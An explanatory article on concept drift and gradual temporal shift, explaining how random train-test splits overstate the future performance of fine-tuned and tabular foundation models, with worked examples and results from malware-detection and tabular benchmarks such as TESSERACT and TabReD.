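# Fine-tuned foundation models under gradual change over time, and what random-split benchmarks miss

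## What are gradual temporal shift and fine-tuning?

Gradual temporal shift is slow change over time in the data a predictive model handles. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on data from a particular task. Both are involved when a company fine-tunes a model on last year's records and uses it on this year's. Developers usually test such a model on records picked at random from the same period as its training data, so a good score may not hold for later records. In *On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models*, Rubachev, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning made TabPFNv2, a pretrained model for tables, the best model on academic datasets with random splits, but that earlier methods remained better on datasets that change gradually.

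### What can change

Let x be the inputs of a prediction problem, such as the columns of a loan application, and y the label, such as whether the borrower later defaulted. At time t, the pairs that reach the model follow some distribution P_t(x, y), which assigns a probability to each combination of input and label. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this distribution the "concept" at time t, and say that drift has occurred between times t and u if P_t(x, y) ≠ P_u(x, y). Standard tests of machine learning models instead assume that examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each one comes independently from the same unchanging distribution.

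Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split the distribution into two factors:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x)

P_t(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P_t(y | x) is how often each label goes with a given input. Either or both factors can change.

Suppose a lender launches a phone app and its applicants become younger. A 25-year-old with a given income and debt is as likely to default as before, but the lender now sees many more 25-year-olds. Only P_t(x) has changed, which is usually called covariate shift. This would not harm a model that had learned P(y | x) exactly, but real models estimate it best where they had plenty of training examples. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Rain does not change what a car is, but the training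 data contained no cars in the rain.

Label frequencies can change too. Suppose the share of late parcels at a delivery firm rises from 5% to 10%, and the firm flags late parcels partly by whether the customer has phoned to ask about them. Such calls are four times as common for late parcels as for punctual ones, and the call rate for each group stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a parcel with a call is late rise from 4 × (0.05/0.95) to 4 × (0.10/0.90), so the probability rises from about 17% to about 31%. A model that still predicts 17% is wrong. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call this prior probability shift, and reserve the term for problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. Webb and colleagues point out that P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y | x) does. Both change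 in the parcel example, because calls become more common and a parcel with a call becomes more likely to be late.

The relation between inputs and labels, P_t(y | x), can change, for instance when slang changes. "Sick" in a product review was once a complaint, but many reviewers later used it as praise, so the same input now goes with a different label. More reviews from the old period would not help, because they use the old meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift and consider it the hardest of the common types of shift.

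They also thought, in 2012, that simultaneous changes in the inputs and in the relation were rarer than either change alone, and impossible to solve at the time. Lu and colleagues disagree about the rarity, writing that the two occur together in many real applications. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) likewise write in *Drift Happens* that the types rarely occur in isolation. They see strong change in both the inputs and the relation in a collection of Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2023, as language, shoppers and the platform evolve. The later view seems more plausible for data that span years. For example, a slang word has to become common before its new meaning can matter to a model, so the inputs change along with the relation.

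The line between the types also depends on which columns the dataset includes. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are less likely to recover anyway. If patients become more severely ill over the years, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the drug works as well as ever at each level of severity. This looks like a change in the relation unless the table has a severity column, in which case it is a change in the inputs. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) uses the older term "hidden context" for such unrecorded causes, and gives the example of a system that predicts the Earth's temperature from past readings alone and grows inaccurate because its data don't include climate change.

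Terminology varies across the literature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found six different terms for the general phenomenon, and one paper with two conflicting definitions of covariate shift. They use "prior probability shift" for a change in P(y), while Webb and colleagues list it among the common names for a change in P(y | x). It is safer to check which factor changes than to rely on an author's label.

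### Gradual change, sudden breaks and seasons

To say how fast a distribution changes, one needs a distance. Webb and colleagues write D(t, u) for the distance between the distributions at times t and u. They leave the choice of distance open, but in their own experiments they use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Their model of a data stream has stable periods with transitions between them. A transition is abrupt if all of it fits within some short duration δ. It is gradual if, over every window of length ν inside it, the distance stays below a limit:

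D(t, t + ν) ≤ μ

Their example of an abrupt change is a stock-market crash, which they contrast with a recession, in which prices move away from their old pattern over an extended period. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the sudden failure of a piece of equipment. Suitable values of δ, ν and μ depend on the field, since a month is a long time in card fraud but negligible in a century of school portraits. The definitions also need stable periods before and after the change, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge, and many real datasets may never have them.

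Small steps can add up, so if the distribution moves by at most 0.02 each month and the distance obeys the triangle inequality, after a year it can be up to 0.24 from where it started. It can be much closer if later steps undo earlier ones. Webb and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between its start and its end, from its path length, which is the total distance travelled in between.

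Seasons are the extreme case. A city's weather changes throughout the year and returns to where it began, so the path is long but the magnitude, climate change aside, is zero. A model can learn seasonal changes from past data, unlike next year's slang, because several full years of data cover every season, including the next one. Real data often combine a yearly cycle with a slow trend, and comparing June with December cannot separate the two.

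Researchers who study data streams use "gradual" more narrowly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a drift gradual when an old and a new distribution coexist for a while, with more and more examples coming from the new one. In symbols, with a share f_t that climbs from 0 to 1:

P_t = (1 − f_t) × P_old + f_t × P_new

Drift is called "incremental" when a single distribution changes continuously, and "gradual" when data come from a mixture of an old and a new distribution, with the new one slowly taking over. For example, technicians replacing a faulty sensor switch between the old and new devices during testing, until all readings come from the new one. Some authors treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift, and the distinction matters little for a model that nobody updates. "Gradual temporal shift" covers both, and means any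 slow change in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them.

### Foundation models and the ways to adapt them

A foundation model is a model pretrained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions to many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Methods for adapting it differ mainly in which weights they change.

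In-context learning changes none of the model's weights. The user puts the training examples into the model's input, alongside the case that needs a prediction, and the model computes its answer from all of them in one pass. To update such a model, the user replaces the examples.

With a frozen encoder, the pretrained weights also stay fixed, but the user trains a small prediction layer on top. The encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and the prediction layer, often just a weighted sum, learns to map that list to the label. Holzinger and Colletti tested nine pretrained image models this way because it separates the quality of the pretrained representation from the effects of fine-tuning.

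Full fine-tuning continues training every weight of a pretrained model. It repeatedly computes the model's error on a batch of examples from the target task and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. To keep the model from memorising the training data, practitioners stop when its score on a separate validation set no longer improves. Rubachev and colleagues, for instance, checked this score every ten steps and stopped after sixteen checks without improvement. The fine-tuning gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the score of the same pretrained model without fine-tuning.

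Fine-tuning can also update only a few weights, such as the last layers or the small set of parameters that rescale signals between layers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps a pretrained matrix W fixed and adds a learned correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million weights, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000. This saves memory in large models, and some researchers expect it to limit overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the training data. But LoRA can take longer than full fine-tuning. On a dataset of California house prices, Rubachev and colleagues measured 155 seconds for full fine-tuning of TabPFNv2, 328 for LoRA, and 12 for in-context prediction without fine-tuning.

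### Foundation models for tables

For decades the default method for tables was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Users train a new set of trees for each table. A tabular foundation model, as *TabICLv2* (2026) describes it, instead takes the whole labelled training table and a new row as input, and returns a probability distribution over the new row's label without changing any weights. This is a form of in-context learning in which the context is table rows rather than text.

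The best-known family is TabPFN, whose second version Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* in January 2025. Its pretraining data were synthetic. The developers wrote a program that invents random processes for generating data, produced about 130 million artificial tables with it, and trained the model to predict held-out labels in each. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) states what this training approximates:

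p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here φ is a possible data-generating process. The model averages the predictions of every process for the new row, weighting each process by how well it explains the training table. How well this works on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles the synthetic ones. According to *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026), TabDPT learns from real tables instead, and Real-TabPFN continues its pretraining on a selection of them.

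The same φ appears in both factors of the formula, so the pretraining objective assumes that one process produced both the training table and the new row. This is the i.i.d. assumption again. If the process has changed since the last training row, the formula's prediction is based on the old process. Synthetic data can be made time-aware, but *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most of these models were trained and evaluated only on i.i.d. data.

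Processing the whole table also takes a lot of compute. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the compute needed for attention, the operation that compares rows with one another, grows with the square of the number of rows, so a table ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. Size limits have nevertheless risen quickly. The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and TabPFNv2 10,000. Prior Labs' report on its own current model, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives a limit of a million rows and claims that tabular foundation models have displaced gradient-boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard i.i.d. benchmarks.

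### Three meanings of "stable"

A model is stable over time if it decays little. Decay is the in-period score (performance on held-out data from the training dates) minus the future score (performance on data from after those dates). Holzinger and Colletti study stability in this sense. A stable model can still perform poorly, since a model that guesses at random has no decay.

In papers on fine-tuning, "stability" often means that repeated training runs give similar results. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, describe how fine-tuning the same language model with different seeds can produce different scores, especially on small datasets. The size of the effect depends on the task. Over five seeds, *Assessing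 the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a variance in accuracy of 18.22 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.07 on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same. These correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 and 0.3 percentage points. On a task like RTE, a small difference between two single runs, on old data or new, may be due entirely to the seed. An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), showed that the best of many runs scores well above the expected score of a single run, so reporting only the best run makes a method look better than it is.

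"Stable" can also describe a method that performs about equally well, relative to its rivals, on every dataset. In research on data streams, stability means that a model retains old knowledge while learning new things. These properties are independent. A model may lose exactly five points a year whatever the seed, or hold up for a decade on one dataset and collapse within months on another. Since studies use the word differently, writers need to specify which sense of "stable" they mean each time.

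Rubachev and colleagues call TabPFNv2 "less stable" on the datasets with temporal shift. They plot each method's improvement over a plain neural network on five subsamples of each dataset, with scores averaged over five seeds. The averaging removes most of the variation between seeds, so "less stable" here means that results are uneven across datasets and subsamples. They suggest temporal shift as a possible cause, but they did not measure whether TabPFNv2 decays faster, which would require comparing each method with its own score on earlier dates.

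## What do random and time-ordered splits measure?

Researchers need two kinds of test to measure a model's decay. In a random split, a researcher shuffles all the records and holds some back for testing, so the test data cover the same dates as the training data. In a time-ordered split, the researcher trains on records from before a cut-off date and tests on records from after it.

Let R_t(f) be the expected error of a model f on a record from period t:

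R_t(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P_t

The loss ℓ could be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes R_t(f) the error rate in period t. If the data cover periods 1 to T, a random split estimates an average over the past:

w_1 R_1(f) + w_2 R_2(f) + … + w_T R_T(f)

Here w_t is the share of records from period t, so at a firm that has grown quickly, recent months dominate the average. A time-ordered split estimates R_{T+h}(f), the error h periods after the cut-off. If the distribution never changes, R_t(f) is the same in every period and the two splits give the same estimate, apart from sampling noise. If it does change, the estimates can differ by any amount, and the random split can't show how much because none of its records come from after period T.

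A time-ordered test still uses old data, because labels for future data aren't available yet. A developer at the start of 2026 might train on records up to the end of 2024, test on 2025, then retrain on everything and use the new model during 2026. Using the 2025 score to estimate performance in 2026 assumes that 2026 differs from earlier years about as much as 2025 did, which is a weaker assumption than no change at all.

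The distance h should match how people will use the model. A card company that retrains every week needs to know the error one week ahead. A lender that learns about defaults only after a year has no labels for its newest loans, so its model is already a year out of date when first used.

### When a random split is the right test

The right split depends on how the model will be used as well as on the data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tables, illustrates this with two fraud analysts who share one set of transactions. Alice wants to find past fraudulent transactions so that investigators can follow them up. She should use a random split, because her model will have labelled transactions from the same weeks as the ones she wants to check. A time-ordered split would remove those labelled transactions and underestimate the model's performance. Bob wants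 to stop new fraudulent transactions as they happen. He needs a time-ordered split, because a random split would overestimate the performance of models that exploit information from the same dates as the test data.

Alice's test works because her training and test records are exchangeable. Records Z_1, …, Z_n are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that for every permutation π,

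(Z_1, …, Z_n) and (Z_π(1), …, Z_π(n)) have the same distribution.

I.i.d. records are always exchangeable, but exchangeable records can depend on each other. Suppose a bag holds 100 transactions, five of them fraudulent, and someone draws them out one by one at random. If the first is fraudulent, the second is slightly less likely to be, so the draws are not independent. But every order is equally likely, so the first eighty are a fair guide to the last twenty. The same reasoning applies to random draws from Alice's archive, but it doesn't cover Bob's next transaction, which isn't in the archive.

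Exchangeability can also fail for Alice. If investigators labelled the most suspicious transactions first, her labelled records differ systematically from the unlabelled ones she cares about. A random split of the labelled records would not reveal this difference.

### A threshold that moves

A random split can lead to the wrong choice of model even with unlimited data. For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label in period t be positive when x exceeds 0.05t, so the threshold rises from 0.05 in period 1 to 0.50 in period 10. A developer has the same number of records from each of periods 1 to 8 and wants a model for periods 9 and 10. The model predicts "positive" when x exceeds some threshold c. In period t it is wrong only when x falls between c and 0.05t, so its error rate is |c − 0.05t|.

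One option is to pool all eight periods and fit a single threshold. Any value from 0.20 to 0.25 minimizes the average error, so this example uses the midpoint, 0.225. Its error is 17.5% in period 1, falls to 2.5% in periods 4 and 5, and rises back to 17.5% in period 8, for an average of 10% over the eight periods. In periods 9 and 10, its error is 22.5% and 27.5%.

The developer could instead fit the threshold to period 8 alone, which gives 0.40. The error rate of this model is 35% in period 1, 0% in period 8, 5% in period 9 and 10% in period 10.

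| Model | Threshold | Average error, periods 1–8 | Average error, periods 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to periods 1–8 pooled | 0.225 | 10% | 25% |
| Fitted to period 8 only | 0.40 | 17.5% | 7.5% |

A developer who relied on the random split would choose the pooled model, which later makes more than three times as many errors as the other model. A larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice, because 10% and 17.5% are the correct average error rates over the past.

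Giving the model the date as an input doesn't solve the problem. A decision tree given both x and t can learn a separate threshold for each period and score 0% error on the random split. But it has no branch for periods 9 and 10, so it applies the threshold from period 8 and errs 7.5% of the time. A linear rule that had learned "x − 0.05t is above zero" would also score 0% on the random split and would stay at 0% afterwards, so only a time-ordered test can distinguish the two models.

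### Leakage through neighbours and near-duplicates

In the moving-threshold example, the random split correctly measures the model's performance on past data. With many real tables, it also causes leakage, meaning that the training data contain information about the test cases that helps the model but would not be available when someone needs the prediction.

Random splits can overstate how well a model forecasts, and one reason is that they put records close together in time on both sides of the split. Suppose a table holds the number of bicycles rented in a city each hour, and a researcher puts a random 80% of the hours into the training set. Only about 4% of test hours (0.2 × 0.2) have both neighbouring hours in the test set too. For the other 96%, the model has seen the hour before, the hour after or both, and can do well by guessing a value between those of the nearest training hours.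 It can't do this when the city wants a forecast of tomorrow's rentals. A time-ordered split is closer to that task, because only the first test hour directly follows a training hour.

Near-duplicates have the same effect. When a table contains several almost identical records, a random split will usually put some on each side, and a model that has memorised one can recognise the others. A time-ordered split keeps copies made at about the same date together, but it can still separate a customer's December records from their January ones. Researchers handle these cases with a grouped split, which keeps all records from one customer or hospital on the same side. *Beyond IID* points out that a grouped split doesn't remove the effects of time, just as a time-ordered split doesn't remove group structure. Its test of wrongly chosen splits covers only two grouped tables and no time-ordered ones.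 On those two, the model rankings from random and grouped splits agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60 (1 means identical rankings).

Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabReD*, a benchmark of eight industrial tables with time-ordered splits, and audited 100 classification and regression datasets from earlier academic benchmarks. They found leaks in 11, which they traced to mistakes in data preparation, near-duplicates and unsuitable splits. The 11 include widely used tables on electricity prices, bicycle rentals and comments on Facebook. One weather dataset was originally published with a separate test set for shifted data, but later researchers mostly used its random split, which leaks information across time.

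Excluding datasets with other defects, they counted 53 that might drift because the data was collected over time. Only 15 of these had timestamps that would allow a time-ordered split. The 53 is an upper bound on the number that drift, because they judged by how the data was collected and did not measure change. The other 38 can't be checked because their records lack the dates needed to sort them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) similarly recommends choosing security datasets first for their time coverage, since no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal drift.

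Rubachev and colleagues regard time-based splits as standard industrial practice for data collected over time. *Beyond IID* is more permissive and treats Alice's random split as correct even for data that drift. This second position is right in principle, but in practice many public tables come without a stated use, and most conceivable uses for a table of electricity prices or flight delays involve the future.

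### Inflated scores in malware detection

Research on Android malware demonstrated the problem early and on a large scale. Published detectors had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses the order in which an app's functions call one another.

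The Android malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 under ten-fold cross-validation, a form of random split in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. When the same detectors were trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Malware comes in families of closely related variants. Cross-validation usually puts at least one member of each family into the training set, which makes the others easy to recognise. In real use, new families keep appearing. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the two detectors on later apps and tested them on earlier ones, the detectors scored 0.76 and 0.49, well above their scores on future apps. Old families were apparently still common enough in the later data for the detectors to learn them.

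Some of the drop may come from training on less data, which would lower the score even if malware never changed. In cross-validation, each detector trained on roughly 117,000 apps, while in the time-ordered test it trained only on apps from 2014. Rubachev and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in the 2024 version of *TabReD*. They made three time-ordered splits of each table and matched each with a random split that had equally large training, validation and test sets.

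*AndroTruth* (2025) tests models that assign malware to families, using only test samples whose family also appears in the training data. Time-ordered scores were still substantially worse than those from random five-fold tests, so new families cannot fully explain the gap, and known families must also change over time.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
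2. Malware and harmless apps must come from the same time windows. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising the date, for instance from newer Android functions that appear only in the harmless apps.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the real world.

Breaking the third rule can hide the effect of time completely. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the two detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 on future apps. Flagging every app as malware would give a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.95.

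To summarise a detector's performance over the whole test period, they split it into N slots, such as months, and computed the area under the curve of scores f_1, …, f_N. They call this AUT, for "area under time":

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

Over 24 months, DREBIN reached an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a deep neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. DREBIN and the neural network had looked about equally good in cross-validation. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months after training, so a team that retrained often might prefer it. AUT doesn't show how performance changes from month to month, since monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give the same value as a steady 0.6.

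A time-ordered test also requires correct dates. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared several kinds of timestamp for the same apps. An app's file contains a modification date, but attackers can change it, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Another common choice is the day someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. For malware from 2023, these dates matched the real upload dates on Google Play no better than randomly assigned later dates did. Sorting by VirusTotal dates would mix old and new apps on both sides of the cut-off. Chow and colleagues recommend the date the app was published on the app market.

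### One cut-off or several

The simplest time-ordered test splits the data at one date, and its result depends heavily on which date is chosen. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". They trained five malware detectors on one year of data and tested them on the next, then moved both years forward and repeated the test. The table gives the AUT of three of the detectors on one of the study's two datasets, Transcendent, which satisfies all of TESSERACT's rules.

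| Detector | Train 2014, test 2015 | Train 2015, test 2016 | Train 2016, test 2017 | Train 2017, test 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

A researcher who tested only on 2018, the most recent year and the natural choice, would conclude that MalScan was the best of the three. In every other year it was the worst, by at least 0.02 and usually far more. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the cut-offs. A standard deviation from four values is very uncertain, but the individual scores are enough to show that one year isn't a reliable guide. Scores on the other dataset, APIGraph, mostly varied less, so how much the choice of test year matters also depends on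 the data.

BeyondArena sets a test horizon for each table to suit its application, then moves the cut-off back to create several train-test pairs. Every training set contains at least half of the original data, because the researchers consider a smaller one too unrepresentative of the application. This limits how far back the cut-offs can go, so the test periods for a table covering two years may all fall in the second year.

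Researchers also have to choose whether the training window expands or slides as the cut-off moves. With an expanding window, the model trains on everything up to each cut-off, as most users would in practice, but later cut-offs have more training data. A sliding window keeps the training period the same length by dropping the oldest records. In *AndroTruth*, one malware-family classifier's F1, averaged over families, rose from 42.63% with a 2020 cut-off to 62.10% with a 2022 cut-off. The later model had more training data and a shorter period to predict, so the rise doesn't show that malware had begun to change more slowly.

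Short test periods make the scores noisy. Transcendent, for example, has only 75 samples for December 2016, few enough to distort a monthly average. Longer periods reduce the noise but make the distance h less precise. *LAMDA* (2025), an Android malware benchmark, divides its test data by distance into three sets: one from the same years as the training data, a "near" one from 2016 and 2017, and a "far" one from 2018 to 2025. Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, within the near set, so even a two-year test period can be too long to show when a change happened.

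### The matrix of training cut-offs and test periods

The most complete protocol tests every model on every period. Holzinger and Colletti divide a dataset into K periods and train a model f_i on all data up to the end of period i, for each i. They then fill in a K × K matrix:

M_ij = performance of f_i on data from period j

They hold back 30% of every period as test data. When period j lies within the training dates, they test only on this held-out part. When j lies in the future, they use all of its records, as the model has seen none of them. Three numbers summarise the matrix:

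- In-period score = the average of M_ii over all i
- Future score = the average of M_ij over all pairs with j > i
- Decay = in-period score − future score, as before, but with the sign reversed for measures such as squared error, where lower is better

The diagonal entry M_ii covers only the last training period, while a random split of the whole training set averages over all training periods. In the moving-threshold example, the pooled model errs 10% of the time on a random split of periods 1 to 8 but 17.5% of the time on period 8. Its later error of 25% is therefore a decay of 15 points from the random-split error, but 7.5 points from the period 8 error.

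The matrix below gives the error rates, in per cent, for that example, with a pooled threshold fitted to all periods up to each cut-off. For brevity, it includes only even-numbered cut-offs and test periods.

| Trained on periods | Test: 2 | Test: 4 | Test: 6 | Test: 8 | Test: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | **2.5** | 12.5 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 |
| 1–4 | 2.5 | **7.5** | 17.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
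| 1–6 | 7.5 | 2.5 | **12.5** | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 1–8 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | **17.5** | 27.5 |
| 1–10 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | **22.5** |

The in-period error, the average of the bold diagonal, is 12.5%. The future error, the average of the ten entries to the right of the diagonal, is 27.5%, so the decay is 15 points. If the developer instead fits each threshold to the latest period only, the in-period error falls to 0% and the future error to 20%, but the decay rises to 20 points. The second method decays more but has a lower error in every future period, so decay is a poor basis for choosing a model unless the future error is also considered.

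Even the difference in decay is misleading here, because both methods lose exactly 5 points per period from any given cut-off. The summary figures differ because the two averages weight the cut-offs differently. Each cut-off contributes one entry to the diagonal, but the earliest contributes four entries to the future score and the last contributes none. The pooled model has its lowest in-period errors at the early cut-offs, so its in-period average is too high for a fair comparison. Holzinger and Colletti also report decay separately for individual cut-offs, which avoids this problem and is preferable when a model's in-period score changes over the years.

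The main drawback is the compute required. Ten periods require ten trained models, or fifty with five random seeds per period. Training takes little compute for a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder, but can take a lot for full fine-tuning of a large model. Neighbouring entries also share most of their training data, so a matrix with 45 future entries provides far fewer than 45 independent tests.

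### When later data are harder

A lower score on later data doesn't prove that the model is out of date, because the later data may be harder for any model. If the rule linking inputs to labels never changes but the share of unpredictably wrong labels rises from 5% to 15%, a perfect model's accuracy would fall from 95% to 85%, and retraining wouldn't help. In the moving-threshold example, by contrast, a model fitted to period 10 would make no errors on that period's data, so all of the older models' errors there come from being out of date.

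Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two causes by comparing the old model with an "oracle", a model trained on the period under test. Let A(t, u) be the accuracy in period u of a model trained on period t. The share of the achievable accuracy that the old model keeps is

g(t, u) = A(t, u) / A(u, u)

They cap this ratio at 1, in case the old model beats the oracle. Their temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods divided by the oracles' average accuracy over the same periods. It is close to 1 if the old model does nearly as well as freshly trained ones.

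Their clearest example comes from Yearbook, a dataset of American school portraits that models classify as male or female. Around 1970, one model's accuracy fell from about 99% on its own period to about 77% on later ones, but its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that the oracles averaged roughly 86% (77/0.90). Of the 22 points lost, then, about 13 were lost because the later portraits were harder even for new models, and about 9 because the model was old. Iovine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to difficulty, which seems right here, though 9 points is still a substantial loss.

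This method depends on a good oracle. If a period has few examples, a model trained on it alone will be weak, and the data will look harder than they are. Ratios of accuracies can also make a poor model look respectable. On the later Yearbook portraits, random guessing would be right half the time and get an adaptation score of about 58%. The score can also rank two methods differently than accuracy does. On a set of satellite images, a method designed to preserve old knowledge scored 80.1% and ordinary fine-tuning on each new year scored 75.9%, but fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on future images (27.1% against 26.8%).

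Iovine and colleagues also measure how long a model lasts. Their stability horizon is the largest distance h at which g(t, t + h) is still above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, which allows a model to lose 40% of the achievable accuracy, the fine-tuned satellite model lasted 5.1 years on average. Their drift horizon is the time until the accumulated change in accuracy passes a threshold. It averaged about six years for most methods, which they interpret as a common limit on how long the models adapt. The evidence for such a limit is weak, because the data extended only six years ahead and they recorded a 7 whenever a model had not crossed the threshold by then. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten values were 7. The drift horizon also uses plain accuracy without the oracle, so either harder data or an outdated model can shorten it.

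All of these measures need labels from the later period, so they can explain a past decline but can't predict one. For a fine-tuned foundation model, a fair oracle would be the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the later period, with the same number of examples and the same training procedure. If the oracle had more data, the old model would look more outdated than it is.

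## Does a better score on a random split predict a better score later?

A developer who picks the model with the best score on a random split assumes that it will also be the best model later. Every model's score may fall, but the choice is still right if their ranking stays the same. The ranking usually holds when models differ widely in quality. But developers more often have to choose among a few strong candidates, whose ranking can easily change.

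### The same tables split both ways

The most direct test for tables is the comparison of matched time-ordered and random splits in the 2024 version of *TabReD*. Rubachev and colleagues slid a window along each table's timeline to get the time-ordered splits, and averaged all results over three splits and 15 random seeds. They ran four models:

- an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a plain neural network that serves as the baseline
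- MLP-PLR, a similar network with numerical embeddings, which turn each number in the table into a list of numbers before the network uses it
- XGBoost, a popular implementation of gradient-boosted trees
- TabR, a retrieval-based model, which predicts by finding similar training rows and combining their labels

Scores were generally worse on the time-ordered test sets, and the ranking of the models changed on some tables. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight tables. On random splits, TabR beat the MLP at predicting restaurant cooking times and insurance sales, and beat XGBoost at predicting temperatures. On the benchmark's standard time-ordered splits, it was slightly worse than the MLP on cooking times and insurance, and level with XGBoost on temperatures.

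Scores also generally varied more between seeds on the time-ordered test sets, most clearly for house prices, grocery delivery times and shop offers. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can therefore score almost the same on old data and noticeably differently on new data, so a random split is of little help in choosing between them.

In the final version, published in 2025, Rubachev and colleagues found that XGBoost was on average 2.02% better than the MLP on random splits, but only 0.91% better on time-ordered ones. Its lead over MLP-PLR fell from 1.55 percentage points to 0.30. They suggest that trees may be less robust to shift or may exploit leakage in the random splits. Either would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from this experiment which is right. In both cases, a team that chose XGBoost because of its random-split score would later get less than half the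 advantage it expected.

### Which techniques kept their advantage

The main benchmark uses time-ordered splits for all its tables, which include Moscow property sales, loan defaults, travel times and temperatures. The tables typically have hundreds of columns, while the median in the academic benchmarks is between 10 and 23. Rubachev and colleagues tested 18 methods on these tables. None was a pretrained foundation model, so the results apply to models trained from scratch on each table.

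The techniques included ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and two recipes that train a network for much longer on randomly altered copies of the rows. One of these recipes also trains the network to reconstruct the original rows. ModernNCA is a second retrieval-based model. The table gives each method's average percentage improvement over the MLP, first on an academic benchmark of ten datasets and then on TabReD. The last column gives the method's average rank over the eight TabReD datasets with time-ordered splits, where lower is better.

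| Method | Academic benchmark | TabReD, random splits | TabReD, time-ordered splits | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of MLP-PLRs | 2.47 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 2.4 |
| XGBoost | 2.21 | 2.02 | 0.91 | 2.9 |
| MLP-PLR | 1.68 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| Ensemble of MLPs | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| ModernNCA | 1.80 | not tested | −1.05 | 5.6 |
| TabR | 1.34 | 0.60 | −2.78 | 6.0 |
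| Long training | 1.34 | not tested | −1.48 | 6.0 |
| Long training with reconstruction | 1.30 | −0.47 | −1.98 | 6.8 |

On TabReD, ensembles and numerical embeddings still improved on the MLP, but retrieval-based models and long training recipes did worse than the MLP, though they had beaten it on academic data. The best ensemble and XGBoost are close at the top of the ranking. Their ranks each vary by about 1.5 places from table to table, so a gap of half a place means little.

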